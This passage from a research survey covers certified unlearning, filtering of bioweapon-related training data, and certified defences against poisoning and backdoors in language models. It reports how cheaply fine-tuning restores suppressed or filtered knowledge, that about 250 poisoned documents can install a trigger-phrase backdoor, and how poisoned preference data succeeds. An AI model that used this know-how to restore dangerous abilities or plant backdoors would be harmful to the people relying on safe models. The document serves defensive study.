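$$\sigma^2=\frac{72\,\gamma\lambda\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}\left(C_0(1-\gamma\lambda)^T+\frac{C_1}{\lambda}\right)^2 .$$

The theorem's second formula is for γλ between ½ and 1, where each update removes more than half of every weight. For other settings, Koloskova and colleagues use a more exact calculation.

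With C₀ = C₁ = 1, γ = 0.01 and no weight decay, the best choice is 100 updates with σ ≈ 2.0, compared with 9.7 for output perturbation. The noise over all 100 updates adds up to about 20, more than output perturbation adds in its single step, but the gradient steps between noise additions can repair some of the damage.

A variant clips the whole model, instead of the gradient, at every update. Each update then reduces δ and leaves ε unchanged. At ε = 1, with noise equal to the clipping length, δ falls by about half with each update, so it goes from 1 to below 10⁻⁵ in 18 updates.

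The proof does not require the loss to be convex, smooth or bounded, and it holds no matter how the developer trained the original model. The developer sets every quantity in the formulas.

Koloskova and colleagues tested both versions at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, deleting a random 10% of the data. Their networks had about 4,000 weights for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 20,000 for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-clipping version took 10 epochs (passes through the data) to reach 40% accuracy, while output perturbation took 12 and retraining took 18. Gradient clipping reached 50% after 23 epochs, and retraining did so after 30. These accuracies are low because the network is small.

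A harder test used ResNet-18, an image network with about 11 million weights, already trained on public pictures. Its weights were frozen, and a small three-layer network was trained on its output. Only this small network was trained on private data, so unlearning only had to change its weights. Unlearning reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10% faster than retraining. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 60% after 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. A version trained with DP-SGD never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100, even with a weaker guarantee of ε = 50 and a forget set of only 0.5%.

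### Does anything of the original model survive?

Accuracy collapses during the noisy updates and then recovers quickly. Koloskova and colleagues attribute the recovery to useful information left over from the original model, but their settings would preserve little of it. In the 10-epoch run on CIFAR-10, they shrank the model's parameter vector to a length of 0.1 and then added noise of length about 12 at each of ten updates.

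Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, explain why the guarantee causes this problem. The proof covers any two starting models, including a trained model and one with random weights. Suppose that, at ε = 1, unlearning from the trained model misses a target accuracy in 5% of runs. Starting from random weights, the same procedure can then miss it in at most 0.05 × e ≈ 13.6% of runs. So if the procedure takes less time than retraining, it is also a faster way to train from scratch.

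Dolgova and Stich call this a tension rather than a strict impossibility, because reaching a target slightly less reliably might take much less time. Still, it makes the measured savings weak evidence that starting from the original model helped at all, because starting from random weights should have given nearly the same savings.

The method also performed poorly on a larger network. On ViT-Tiny, an image model with between 5 and 6 million weights, noisy fine-tuning cut CIFAR-10 accuracy from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it. Dolgova and Stich changed the method by dividing the weights into blocks and adding noise to one block at a time. They also replaced the worst-case distance 2C₀ with Δ, an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. To estimate Δ, they trained ten pairs of models with the same starting weights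 and data order, leaving the forget set out of the training data for one model in each pair. The guarantee no longer covers random starting weights, so the argument above does not apply to it.

With these changes, ViT-Tiny recovered to about 90% accuracy at ε = 50 in about a minute and a half. In a test that deleted one CIFAR-10 class at a time from a fully trained ResNet-18, average test accuracy was 83.8%, compared with 85.3% for retraining, and unlearning took 0.8 minutes instead of 44. But the certificate for ResNet-18 has ε = 165,000. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ then has more than 71,000 digits, so the certificate rules out nothing. Even ε = 30, the lowest value in the ViT-Tiny tests, allows a probability to change by a factor of ten trillion.

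### Rewinding to a checkpoint

Developers often save copies of a model during training. The method of Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, returns to one of these checkpoints and repeats the rest of the training without the forget set:

1. Train for T steps of gradient descent, and save the weights K steps before the end. Add Gaussian noise to the final weights before using the model.
2. When a deletion request arrives, load the checkpoint and take K steps on the retain set.
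3. Add fresh Gaussian noise to the result.

If nobody saved a checkpoint, the developer can reconstruct one by solving the gradient steps backwards. The reference model is fully retrained, with the same noise added at the end.

The checkpoint has already drifted away from the path that retraining would have taken. If no example's gradient is longer than G, deleting m of n records adds at most 2ηGm/(n − m) to the gap at each step before the checkpoint, where η is the learning rate. An existing gap can also widen by itself, because gradients differ from place to place. The smoothness constant L limits how quickly they differ. The noise needed is

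$$\sigma=\frac{2mG\,h(K)\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{Ln\varepsilon},\qquad h(K)=\left[\left(1+\frac{\eta Ln}{n-m}\right)^{T-K}-1\right](1+\eta L)^K .$$

The powers in h(K) make the noise grow exponentially with the length of training. With 1,000 steps, η = 0.01, G = L = 1, ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and 1% of the data deleted, σ is about 2,240 without rewinding. Repeating 74% of the steps lowers it only to 1,930, and repeating 99% lowers it to 194. If L were 0.1, σ would be 1.7 without rewinding. An earlier method, Langevin unlearning, also suffers from exponential growth. Its creators had called its non-convex bound too loose for practical use for that reason, so Mu and Klabjan left it out of their experiments.

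The tests deleted all data from certain people, 1% to 2% of the total, which is more realistic than deleting random examples. One network used intensive-care records to predict whether a hospital stay would last more than a week. The other, a ResNet-18, classified photographs of 100 celebrities as male or female. The score was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. On the hospital data, rewinding and retraining both scored about 0.73. On the photographs, rewinding and repeating 74% of the training scored 0.953, while retraining scored 0.984.

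The score on the deleted celebrities' photographs fell from 0.999 to 0.900, which Mu and Klabjan count as a sign of forgetting. But the model retrained without those photographs scored 0.946, so some of the fall is probably damage from the noise.

These comparisons used a fixed noise of 0.01 rather than calculating it from a chosen ε. The proof also assumes that every step uses the whole dataset, but the experiments used batches of 512 or 2,048 examples.

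### A Newton step without convexity

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, adapt the Newton method for linear models:

1. During training, keep the length of the weights at or below C.
2. When a request arrives, add λ to every diagonal entry of the Hessian. If λ is large enough, the adjusted loss curves upward in every direction near the current weights.
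3. Estimate the Newton step from a random sample of retained examples, without inverting the full matrix. On a small network this was 470 times faster than exact inversion.
4. Take the step, and add Gaussian noise by the standard formula, $\sigma=\Delta\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\varepsilon$.

In this method, Δ is an upper bound on the distance from the retrained model:

$$\Delta=2C\cdot\frac{\lambda+CM}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda}\;+\;CL\left(\frac18+32\cdot\frac{L+\lambda}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda}\cdot\sqrt{\ln\frac{d}{\rho}}\right).$$

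L and M limit how fast the gradient and the Hessian can change, $\lambda_{\min}$ is the lowest curvature at the trained weights, d is the number of weights, and ρ is the chance that the bound fails. The first term applies even when the inverse is exact, and the second covers the error from estimating it. An April 2026 revision added the factor λ + L, which had been missing from the second term.

The bound does not show that the Newton step brings the original model closer to the retrained one. Both models have length at most C, so they are at most 2C apart even without the step. The first term of the bound alone is at least 2C unless $\lambda_{\min}$ exceeds MC, and in a neural network $\lambda_{\min}$ is usually zero or negative. A developer could therefore claim a stronger certificate by skipping the step and adding noise to the original model.

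Zhang and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. In a test with C = 20, they varied λ from 0 to 10,000 and calculated bounds between 43.8 and 35,078, all above 2C = 40. The measured distance from the retrained model stayed around 26. It was smallest at the largest λ, where the step is almost zero, so the step brought the model no closer to the retrained one. With the corrected formula and the settings used for ResNet-18, Δ is around 2,850 at ρ = 0.05.

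Researchers tested unlearning by deleting 1,000 training examples from each of three networks: a small one for MNIST, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 for photographs of house numbers. Unlearning was over ten times faster than retraining. After unlearning, the ResNet-18 scored 92.9% on test data, compared with 93.3% for the retrained model. An attack designed to recognise deleted examples did about as well on the unlearned models as on retrained ones, or slightly worse. However, the CIFAR-10 network still classified 87.8% of the deleted examples correctly, compared with 88.0% before unlearning and 82.7% for the retrained network.

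Zhang and colleagues report ε between 100 and 5,000 with δ between 0.1 and 1. With δ at 0.1, the guarantee can fail completely one time in ten, and with δ at 1 there is no guarantee. They also acknowledge that the noise their formula gives must be increased when ε is above 1.

### Constants that nobody can measure

The smoothness constant L has to hold for every setting of the weights that might come up in the proof. Mu and Klabjan estimate L and G by sampling, but a sample can't rule out a larger value elsewhere. Many networks also use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The gradient jumps where the input crosses zero, so such a network may have no finite L.

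Zhang and colleagues consider these constants intractable for real networks and choose L = M = 1 and $\lambda_{\min}=0$. They argue that the certificate holds for any choice and that only its ε becomes imprecise. But if the true constants are larger, the true ε is also larger by an unknown factor, so the reported ε is not the upper limit that a certificate is meant to provide. In the rewinding example, underestimating L by a factor of ten makes the calculated noise about 1,300 times too small. *WARP* (2025), which adds noise to deep ResNets as a defence against privacy attacks, instead treats its calculated ε as a noise level and not as a guarantee, because none of the formal conditions hold for its networks.

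Dolgova and Stich replace such constants with a distance measured on ten pairs of models, which is a small sample. Even if all ten distances are below Δ, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of pairs would exceed it. Lowering that bound to 10⁻⁵, to match their δ, would take about 300,000 pairs. Dolgova and Stich present the certificate as conditional on Δ, and show how to recalculate it without repeating the unlearning if Δ proves too low. Doubling the distance quadruples the main part of ε.

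### How large are the certified models?

The table shows the largest fully trained network in each set of experiments.

| | Noisy fine-tuning | Block-wise version | Rewinding | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Koloskova and colleagues | Dolgova and Stich | Mu and Klabjan | Zhang and colleagues |
| Noise depends on | Clipping lengths C₀ and C₁ | Estimated distance Δ, and C₁ | G, and exponentially on L and the number of steps | C, L, M and the curvature |
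| Assumptions | None about the loss | Δ is large enough | Smooth loss, bounded gradients, full-batch training | Smooth gradient and Hessian, bounded weights, large λ |
| Network and data | 20,000 weights, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, faces | ResNet-18, house numbers |
| ε and δ | 1 and 10⁻⁵ | 165,000 and 10⁻³ | Fixed noise of 0.01, not set from ε | 100 to 5,000 and 0.1 to 1 |
| Result compared with retraining | Same target accuracy (50%) | 83.8% against 85.3% | AUC 0.953 against 0.984 | 92.9% against 93.3% |
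| Cost compared with retraining | 23 epochs against 30 | 0.8 minutes against 44 | 74% of the steps | Less than a tenth |

ResNet-18, with about 11 million weights, is the largest network here, but none of its certificates gives meaningful protection. The only certificates with a small ε and no unmeasured constants cover about 20,000 trained weights. Developers seldom publish the size of frontier language models, but some open-weight models have about a trillion weights, roughly 90,000 times as many as ResNet-18 and 50 million times as many as the 20,000-weight network. At the same σ, the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights, so it would be about 7,000 times greater for a trillion-weight model than for the 20,000-weight network.

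The savings in compute may not carry over either. Image networks usually train on each picture dozens of times, so a few extra epochs add relatively little compute. A language model typically trains on most of its text only once or a few times, so a single epoch on the retain set could take about as much compute as retraining. A more realistic use is to certify a small trained part on top of a frozen model, as Koloskova and colleagues did with ResNet-18. This works only if the frozen part was never trained on the forget set.

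## Does deleting data delete a dangerous ability?

An unlearning certificate concerns the influence of listed training data, but safety researchers usually want a model that cannot help with a dangerous task, such as making a biological weapon. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that people often confuse these two goals. A model may still be able to produce dangerous output after the influence of some data is removed, and blocking that output leaves the data's influence in place.

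### Why a perfect certificate can leave an ability intact

The argument has three steps:

1. A certificate guarantees that the unlearned model is nearly indistinguishable from a reference model trained without the forget set.
2. The reference model may still have the dangerous ability. It may learn the same facts from other documents, infer them from related ones, or receive them in a user's prompt.
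3. The unlearned model may therefore have the ability too, however strong the certificate is.

If the reference model has the ability, a strong certificate requires the unlearned model to keep it, because the inequality holds in both directions. Suppose the reference model answers a dangerous question correctly 60% of the time. With a tiny δ, a model certified at ε = 1 must answer it correctly at least 22% of the time, and one certified at ε = 0 must do so about 60% of the time.

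Bogen and colleagues give a real example of step 2. The developers of CommonCanvas, an image generator, trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. This excluded Disney's own images of Mickey Mouse but not holiday photographs, some of which showed the character. The model therefore produces a recognisable Mickey Mouse when a user asks for one. In safety, the equivalent problem is that harmless facts can combine to reveal a harmful one. A high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, but a model without any high-school chemistry would be of little use to chemists.

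Language models can make some inferences of this kind. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model trained on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities could identify the city as Paris. However, the model had already learned a lot about Paris and only had to connect it to a new label. Working out an unfamiliar laboratory method from scattered hints would be much harder, so this result shows that the problem exists but not how serious it is.

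In *Position*, a paper on the meaning of "machine unlearning", Yoon, Jun and No (2026) accept step 2 but do not regard it as a failure. They argue that a correctly unlearned model should still be able to give information that also appears in data the developer is allowed to use. They want to reserve "unlearning" for removing a precisely listed forget set, with retraining as the standard of success, and to call other goals suppression, editing or alignment. They thus defend the definition of unlearning, but also concede that it is the wrong one for someone who wants to remove an ability.

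The definition of unlearning can require a model to lose an ability that people want to keep. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, a developer trains a model on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission, and the model becomes better at mathematics generally. If a model retrained without that data would lack this skill, a correctly unlearned model must lack it too. A model that only refuses to answer the original questions has not unlearned the data.

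One could also reply that step 2 is only the claim that the reference model *may* have the ability. Several groups have studied how much of the ability remains by training models without the relevant data.

### Leaving the data out from the start

A model that never trained on certain documents satisfies the unlearning definition for those documents with ε = 0. A perfectly unlearned model could do anything that this model can still do without them.

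O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words), with and without text related to biological threats. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to such threats. To filter out the text, they used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on these subjects. The strong filter removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8.42% of documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version also ran a classifier on the documents flagged in the final phase and restored those classified as harmless.

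The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filter also reduced their scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions, though by less than the best methods applied after training did. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. Removing data can therefore remove most of a specific body of knowledge if the forget set is wide enough.

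They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the 24,453 documents. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such run costs less than $100 if the attacker already has suitable documents. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting those documents to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce.

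The filter gave no protection when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered and unfiltered models all answered well. The filtered models lacked the facts but could still use them when given them, so a filtered model with a search tool may regain much of what the filter removed.

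Maiwald and colleagues measured more directly how much a model can infer from the remaining data. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and removed all viral proteins from some of the training sets. In one test, the models ranked mutations by their effect on a protein. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation with laboratory results on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. The models trained without viral proteins thus achieved about 36% of the improvement (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, they improved almost as much as the unfiltered models.

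Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored nearly all the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one high-end chip and cost at most about $80. The cost increased with the size of the model, but Maiwald and colleagues conclude that someone with modest resources and the right data could undo the filter's effect.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They targeted medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous. With the best filter, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

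Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, in the sense that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened. Maiwald and colleagues found the same for proteins. But the filtered models also improved with size, only more slowly. Today's frontier models are far larger than any in these experiments, so a filter that keeps a dangerous ability out of a small model may not work on them.

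Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than for others. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that it has worked for knowledge of whole fields of science and engineering, but not for simple tendencies such as producing toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise facts come from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up a tendency from almost any part of the data. If they are right, deleting data is a poor way to remove a general inclination to deceive or to comply with harmful requests. Casper and colleagues also cite a study of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss in which filtering out technical knowledge was ineffective. They say it is hard to explain why results differ because developers rarely publish how much data they filtered.

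### Suppressing knowledge in a trained model

Most methods that developers call unlearning train an existing model to give the unwanted answers less often, to refuse, or to process the subject in a scrambled way. They do not try to match a retrained model. This takes much less computation than retraining and needs only examples of the subject. It may also be enough if the developer controls all access to the model. Yoon and colleagues agree that a model that never discloses something often meets the practical need, but warn that rephrasing or translating a question can bring back supposedly forgotten content.

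The suppression is especially fragile when other people can change the model's weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites an evaluation by Deeb and Roger in which fine-tuning recovered more than 88% of the lost performance. They fine-tuned on some of the suppressed facts and tested the model on others, so the model must still have contained the facts it was tested on. Even training on harmless text can undo the suppression. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia text, circuit breaking, a leading suppression method, quickly stopped working. The filtered models' scores did not change.

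Rathi and Radford compared filtering with RMU, another widely used suppression method, on models with 1.8 billion parameters. The RMU model started out worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models. But restoring its performance took only 1/13 as many tokens as for the model trained with their best filter, and about two-thirds as many as for the model trained without medical documents.

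According to *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026), simple linear methods can also read information about the forgotten data from a suppressed model's internal activity. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason. A change to the last stage of a model, which turns internal activity into words, can hide an answer completely while the earlier stages keep the information.

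A model can in principle forget through further training, but this can take a long time. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026), a network learned an artificial grammar and then trained on a version with some rules deleted. It soon stopped using those rules, but it could still relearn most of them much faster than a new network could learn them, and this advantage disappeared only after much longer training. Newer suppression methods are also more robust. The best one in *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) stayed close to a model trained only on the retain set while an attacker fine-tuned it on a tenth of the forgotten data, which is encouraging, although the attacker had little data.

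A certificate would rule out such a shortcut. Fine-tuning is a form of post-processing, so at a small ε, an attacker who has only the unlearned model has nearly the same chance of restoring an ability within a given number of steps as one who starts from the retrained model. That chance is small only if the retrained model is itself slow to learn the ability, which the certificate does not guarantee.

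Unlike deletion, suppression can stop a model from using information in its prompt. Circuit breaking did this in the test with biology abstracts, and combining it with filtering gave better protection against several other attacks. None of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

### Who can list the forget set?

In a privacy case, the person who asks for deletion can usually point to an account or a set of records. No one is in that position with a dangerous ability such as making biological weapons, because the company may not know which of its training documents matter, and experts who may know which facts matter normally cannot see the training data.

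Bogen and colleagues mention the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, a harmful item that is easy to specify. Most harmful items are harder to specify because someone has to decide where the subject ends. Yoon and colleagues ask what it would mean for a model to forget that Paris is the capital of France. If the model may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital, it has kept the fact in another form. They conclude that such requests describe a policy about what the model should say, which no list of documents can fully express.

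Listing every document that states a fact would not be enough either. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from short French phrases in some of its English training documents. They also note that some data improve an ability without containing the relevant knowledge. A classifier that looks for dangerous content would miss such data. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers filtering one of the strongest defences available, but acknowledges that research has not established which training content leads to which abilities.

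Even a good classifier will probably miss some copies of a fact that appears in many documents. Suppose it has a 95% chance of catching each relevant document, independently of the others. If a fact appears in 20 documents, there is a 64% chance that at least one survives (1 − 0.95²⁰). If it appears in 1,000, about 50 will survive. Rathi and Radford show that developers can compensate by filtering more strictly, which also removes more harmless text.

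O'Brien and colleagues deliberately chose a wide forget set. If their main training set had 100 million documents, a low guess for 500 billion tokens, the filter removed 8.4 million of them, more than 300 times the number of documents from which they took the key terms. A forget set this wide is practical when a developer is about to train a new model, but it is a serious problem for certified unlearning, where many methods need more noise for a larger forget set.

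### What a certificate for an ability would have to state

The nearest thing to a formal definition comes from *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025). An ideal model should satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{the answer to }x\text{ reveals }k]\;\le\;\tau$$

for every query $x$ and every item $k$ on a list of forbidden knowledge, where τ is a small tolerance, while its general abilities stay about the same. This condition limits what the model reveals and does not mention training data or a reference model. But it is a goal, and a strict reading makes it impossible to meet. One possible query contains the forbidden item and asks the model to repeat it. A model that can copy text will do so, and a model that cannot has lost a general ability. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) instead asks that the model be as uncertain about a fact as one trained without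 it, which brings back the retrained model and the problem in step 2.

A usable certificate would therefore have to specify at least the following:

- the ability, with a test that measures it and a score that counts as dangerous;
- what the attacker may use, including documents in the prompt, search tools, and data and computing power for fine-tuning;
- the highest score that any attacker within those limits can reach, and with what probability;
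- what the same person could achieve without the model.

The last item matters because harm depends on the user as well as the model. Bogen and colleagues describe someone who has nearly everything needed to make a toxic molecule and asks about a single missing reaction. The answer might look harmless in any test of the model alone.

Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the third item can only be a statement about how much an attack costs. A certificate would require proof that every attack costs at least some amount. Current experiments only set an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack. For example, Maiwald and colleagues restored an ability for $80, so the cheapest way to restore it costs at most that much. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks than theirs probably exist. Nobody appears to have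 proved a lower limit for a language model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using resistance to tampering as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable.

A developer could also try to combine a test with an unlearning certificate. If the retrained model rarely gives dangerous answers, a model certified at a small ε and δ rarely does so either. But the developer would have to retrain to measure how often the retrained model gives such answers, and would then no longer need the unlearned model. Yoon and colleagues suggest substituting a smaller retrained model when full retraining is too expensive. This could give false reassurance about dangerous abilities, since the larger filtered protein models were better than the smaller ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations.

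## Can a few bad examples or labels be kept from shaping a model?

To remove bad data from a model, a developer has to know which records are bad. Developers rarely know this when an attacker has poisoned the training data, adding or altering records to change how the model behaves. The attacker may install a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Differential privacy limits the influence of every record in advance, whether it is a training example or a preference label, so the developer does not have to find the poisoned ones. The aim is to limit what an attacker can change by controlling a few records.

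### The bound for k corrupted records

Suppose a training procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and a certain harmful output has probability p when the data are clean. Each corrupted record can multiply this probability by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and add δ, so k of them can raise it to at most

$$e^{k\varepsilon}p+\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

The table shows this bound for p = 0.1%, ignoring δ.

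| Corrupted records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.27% | 5.5% |
| 2 | 0.12% | 0.74% | no limit |
| 5 | 0.16% | 14.8% | no limit |
| 7 | 0.20% | no limit | no limit |
| 50 | 14.8% | no limit | no limit |

"No limit" means that the formula exceeds 100%. Applying the same argument to the chance of avoiding the harmful output gives a limit slightly below 100%, such as 99.9% for seven records at ε = 1. With δ = 10⁻⁵, the second term adds less than 0.1 percentage points for five records at ε = 1.

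The bound holds for every possible output, including responses to a trigger only the attacker knows. But it applies to each record, so someone who wrote fifty of the documents counts as fifty records unless the developer chose the author as the unit of privacy.

The probability p is also hard to measure. It covers the randomness of both training and the model's answers, so a p of 0.1% could mean that every training run produces a model that misbehaves once in a thousand answers, or that one run in a thousand produces a model that always misbehaves. A developer cannot distinguish these cases by testing one finished model, and a developer who suspects poisoning has no clean dataset on which to measure p.

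### How many documents does an attack need?

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents needed to install a backdoor hardly depends on model size. About 250 were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The simple backdoor they tested made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

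The finding suggests that larger datasets are not safer, as they would be if an attacker had to control a fixed share of the data. The privacy bound also depends on the number of corrupted records, since its factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$ doesn't include the size of the dataset or the model. A given ε therefore protects large and small models equally, but the usual values of ε are far too large to protect against 250 corrupted documents. To keep that many documents from raising a probability of 0.1% above 10%, the developer would need an ε of at most ln(100)/250 ≈ 0.018. At ε = 1, the factor $e^{250}$ is more than $10^{108}$, so the bound places no limit on that probability.

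A larger dataset makes a small ε easier to reach, because each document appears in a smaller share of the training batches. Noise may also stop real attacks that the bound does not rule out. *Crowding Out The Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) studies users who jointly alter their data to steer a company's model. The users plant a signal in their examples and give all of those examples a chosen label, which is technically the same as a backdoor attack. In tests on two image datasets and one of bank customers, DP-SGD reduced the group's influence. The paper's theorem gives a minimum for the group's success, and this minimum falls as the noise increases. The group could still exceed the minimum, so the theorem does not certify a defence.

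### A certificate for DP-SGD

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) certifies individual predictions of image classifiers. The developer trains many models on the same data with DP-SGD, each with fresh randomness, and uses the label that most of them choose. If a large enough share of the models choose that label, k changes to the training data cannot change the result. The developer does not need a clean dataset, because if at most k of the actual records are bad, the clean dataset differs by at most k changes, and training on it would have produced the same label.

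The paper uses the whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs, because multiplying a single ε by k would give a much weaker guarantee. It calculates directly how k added or removed records affect each training step, with a separate calculation for each of the k + 1 combinations of additions and removals. It also corrects an earlier certificate by Liu and colleagues, who had overlooked that several corrupted records in one batch can shift the gradient further than one can.

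The experiments used MNIST's digit images and CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. For CIFAR-10, training ran for up to 10 epochs with about 128 pictures per batch and a noise multiplier of 3. According to the paper, the noise at these settings behaves almost like a single bell curve. On that approximation, changing k pictures shifts the result of eight epochs of training by about 0.048k standard deviations. If 90% of the models agree on a label, the label stays the same with up to about 26 changed pictures, and with 99% agreement, up to about 47. For one changed picture, ε is about 0.15 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Group privacy applied to those two values alone would certify only about 10 changes at 90% agreement and about 25 at 99%.

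A backdoor attacker also alters the input at test time, so the developer adds Gaussian noise to the test image and combines the two guarantees. If the trigger moves the image by one standard deviation of that noise, the number of certified changes falls from 26 to about 16. This works for small changes to pixels, but a trigger phrase in a text prompt is not a small change in this sense.

The certificate applies to the majority vote, not to any single model, and estimating the vote shares requires training many models. The models started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so the certificate does not cover poisoned ImageNet images.

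### Splitting the data instead of adding noise

A developer can also limit a record's influence by training many models and using the record in only one of them. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split the training data into shards and train one language model on each, much as the unlearning method SISA does. The models vote on every token. At worst, one corrupted example gives an attacker full control of one model's vote, so k corrupted examples cannot change the result if the winning token leads the runner-up by at least 2k + 1 votes. Unlike the privacy bound, this guarantee involves no probabilities.

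In open-ended text, many changes of wording are harmless, so Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two properties. A response is *stable* if the attacker cannot change it, and *valid* if the attacker cannot turn it into a specified harmful one. Suppose 260 of 500 models vote for "You", 240 vote for "To", and none votes for a harmful token. The certificate for stability covers only nine corrupted examples, because ten could produce a tie between the two harmless words. The attacker would need at least 167 corrupted examples to make a harmful token win, because that token would have to match or overtake both words.

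Their largest test used 50,000 examples of an AI agent choosing a software tool, split into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on each shard. For the median test case, the certificate covered 249 corrupted examples, or 0.5% of the data, about the maximum for 500 models. The models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Even a nearly unanimous vote can be wrong, because the certificate only rules out that an attacker changed the result. An answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds. Running all the models in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware.

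The preference-training experiments used only 20 shards and applied DPO, which trains the language model directly on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. With one corrupted pair, simple voting certified that the first token would stay the same for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. With nine corrupted pairs, this fell to between 10% and 46%, but a run-off between the two leading tokens raised it to between 42% and 62%.

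Ghitu and Wicker conclude that supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, is substantially more secure than preference training. Their experiments do not support this well, because they tested the two methods with different numbers of models and on different tasks. A vote among 20 models can never withstand more than nine corrupted examples, while a vote among 500 can withstand up to 249. Choosing from a list of 150 tools also leaves much less room for disagreement than writing a reply.

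They also tried a real backdoor attack that poisoned about 10% of the preference data. It succeeded up to 49% of the time on single models and at most 6% of the time on the 20-model vote. That much poison would reach every shard, so the vote helped even where the certificate guarantees nothing. However, each of the 20 models trained for only 250 steps, compared with 5,000 for the single model, which may explain part of the difference.

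Splitting is harder to apply to pretraining, where a language model learns from general text. Withstanding 250 poisoned documents would take at least 501 models, each trained on about 0.2% of the text.

### Private training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to get high scores from the reward model. A few dishonest labellers could influence the language model through these scores.

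Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, used differentially private training at every stage:

1. Fine-tune the language model on example answers with DP-SGD.
2. Train the reward model on human comparisons with DP-SGD.
3. Train the language model against the reward model with a private version of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

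Each stage uses separate data, so if no person contributes to more than one stage, the values of ε do not have to be added together. Making only stage 3 private would not be enough, because the reward model affects every gradient in that stage. The preference data would therefore influence every batch, which would invalidate the usual argument that a record has no effect on batches that leave it out.

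In the first test, GPT-2 models learned to complete film reviews in a positive tone. The best private model at ε = 4 had an average reward of 3.37, compared with 3.47 for the best model without privacy and about −0.3 before training. The rewards came from an existing classifier rather than human feedback.

The second test used human preferences between summaries, and privacy lowered scores much more than in the first. At ε = 4, GPT-2 Medium scored 0.65 after stage 1 and 0.92 after stage 3. Without privacy, its score rose from 0.70 to 1.76, so the private version achieved about a quarter of the improvement from human feedback. The share was about 20% for the smaller GPT-2 model and about 57% for the larger one. Wu and colleagues suggest that better tuning, longer training and larger models would help.

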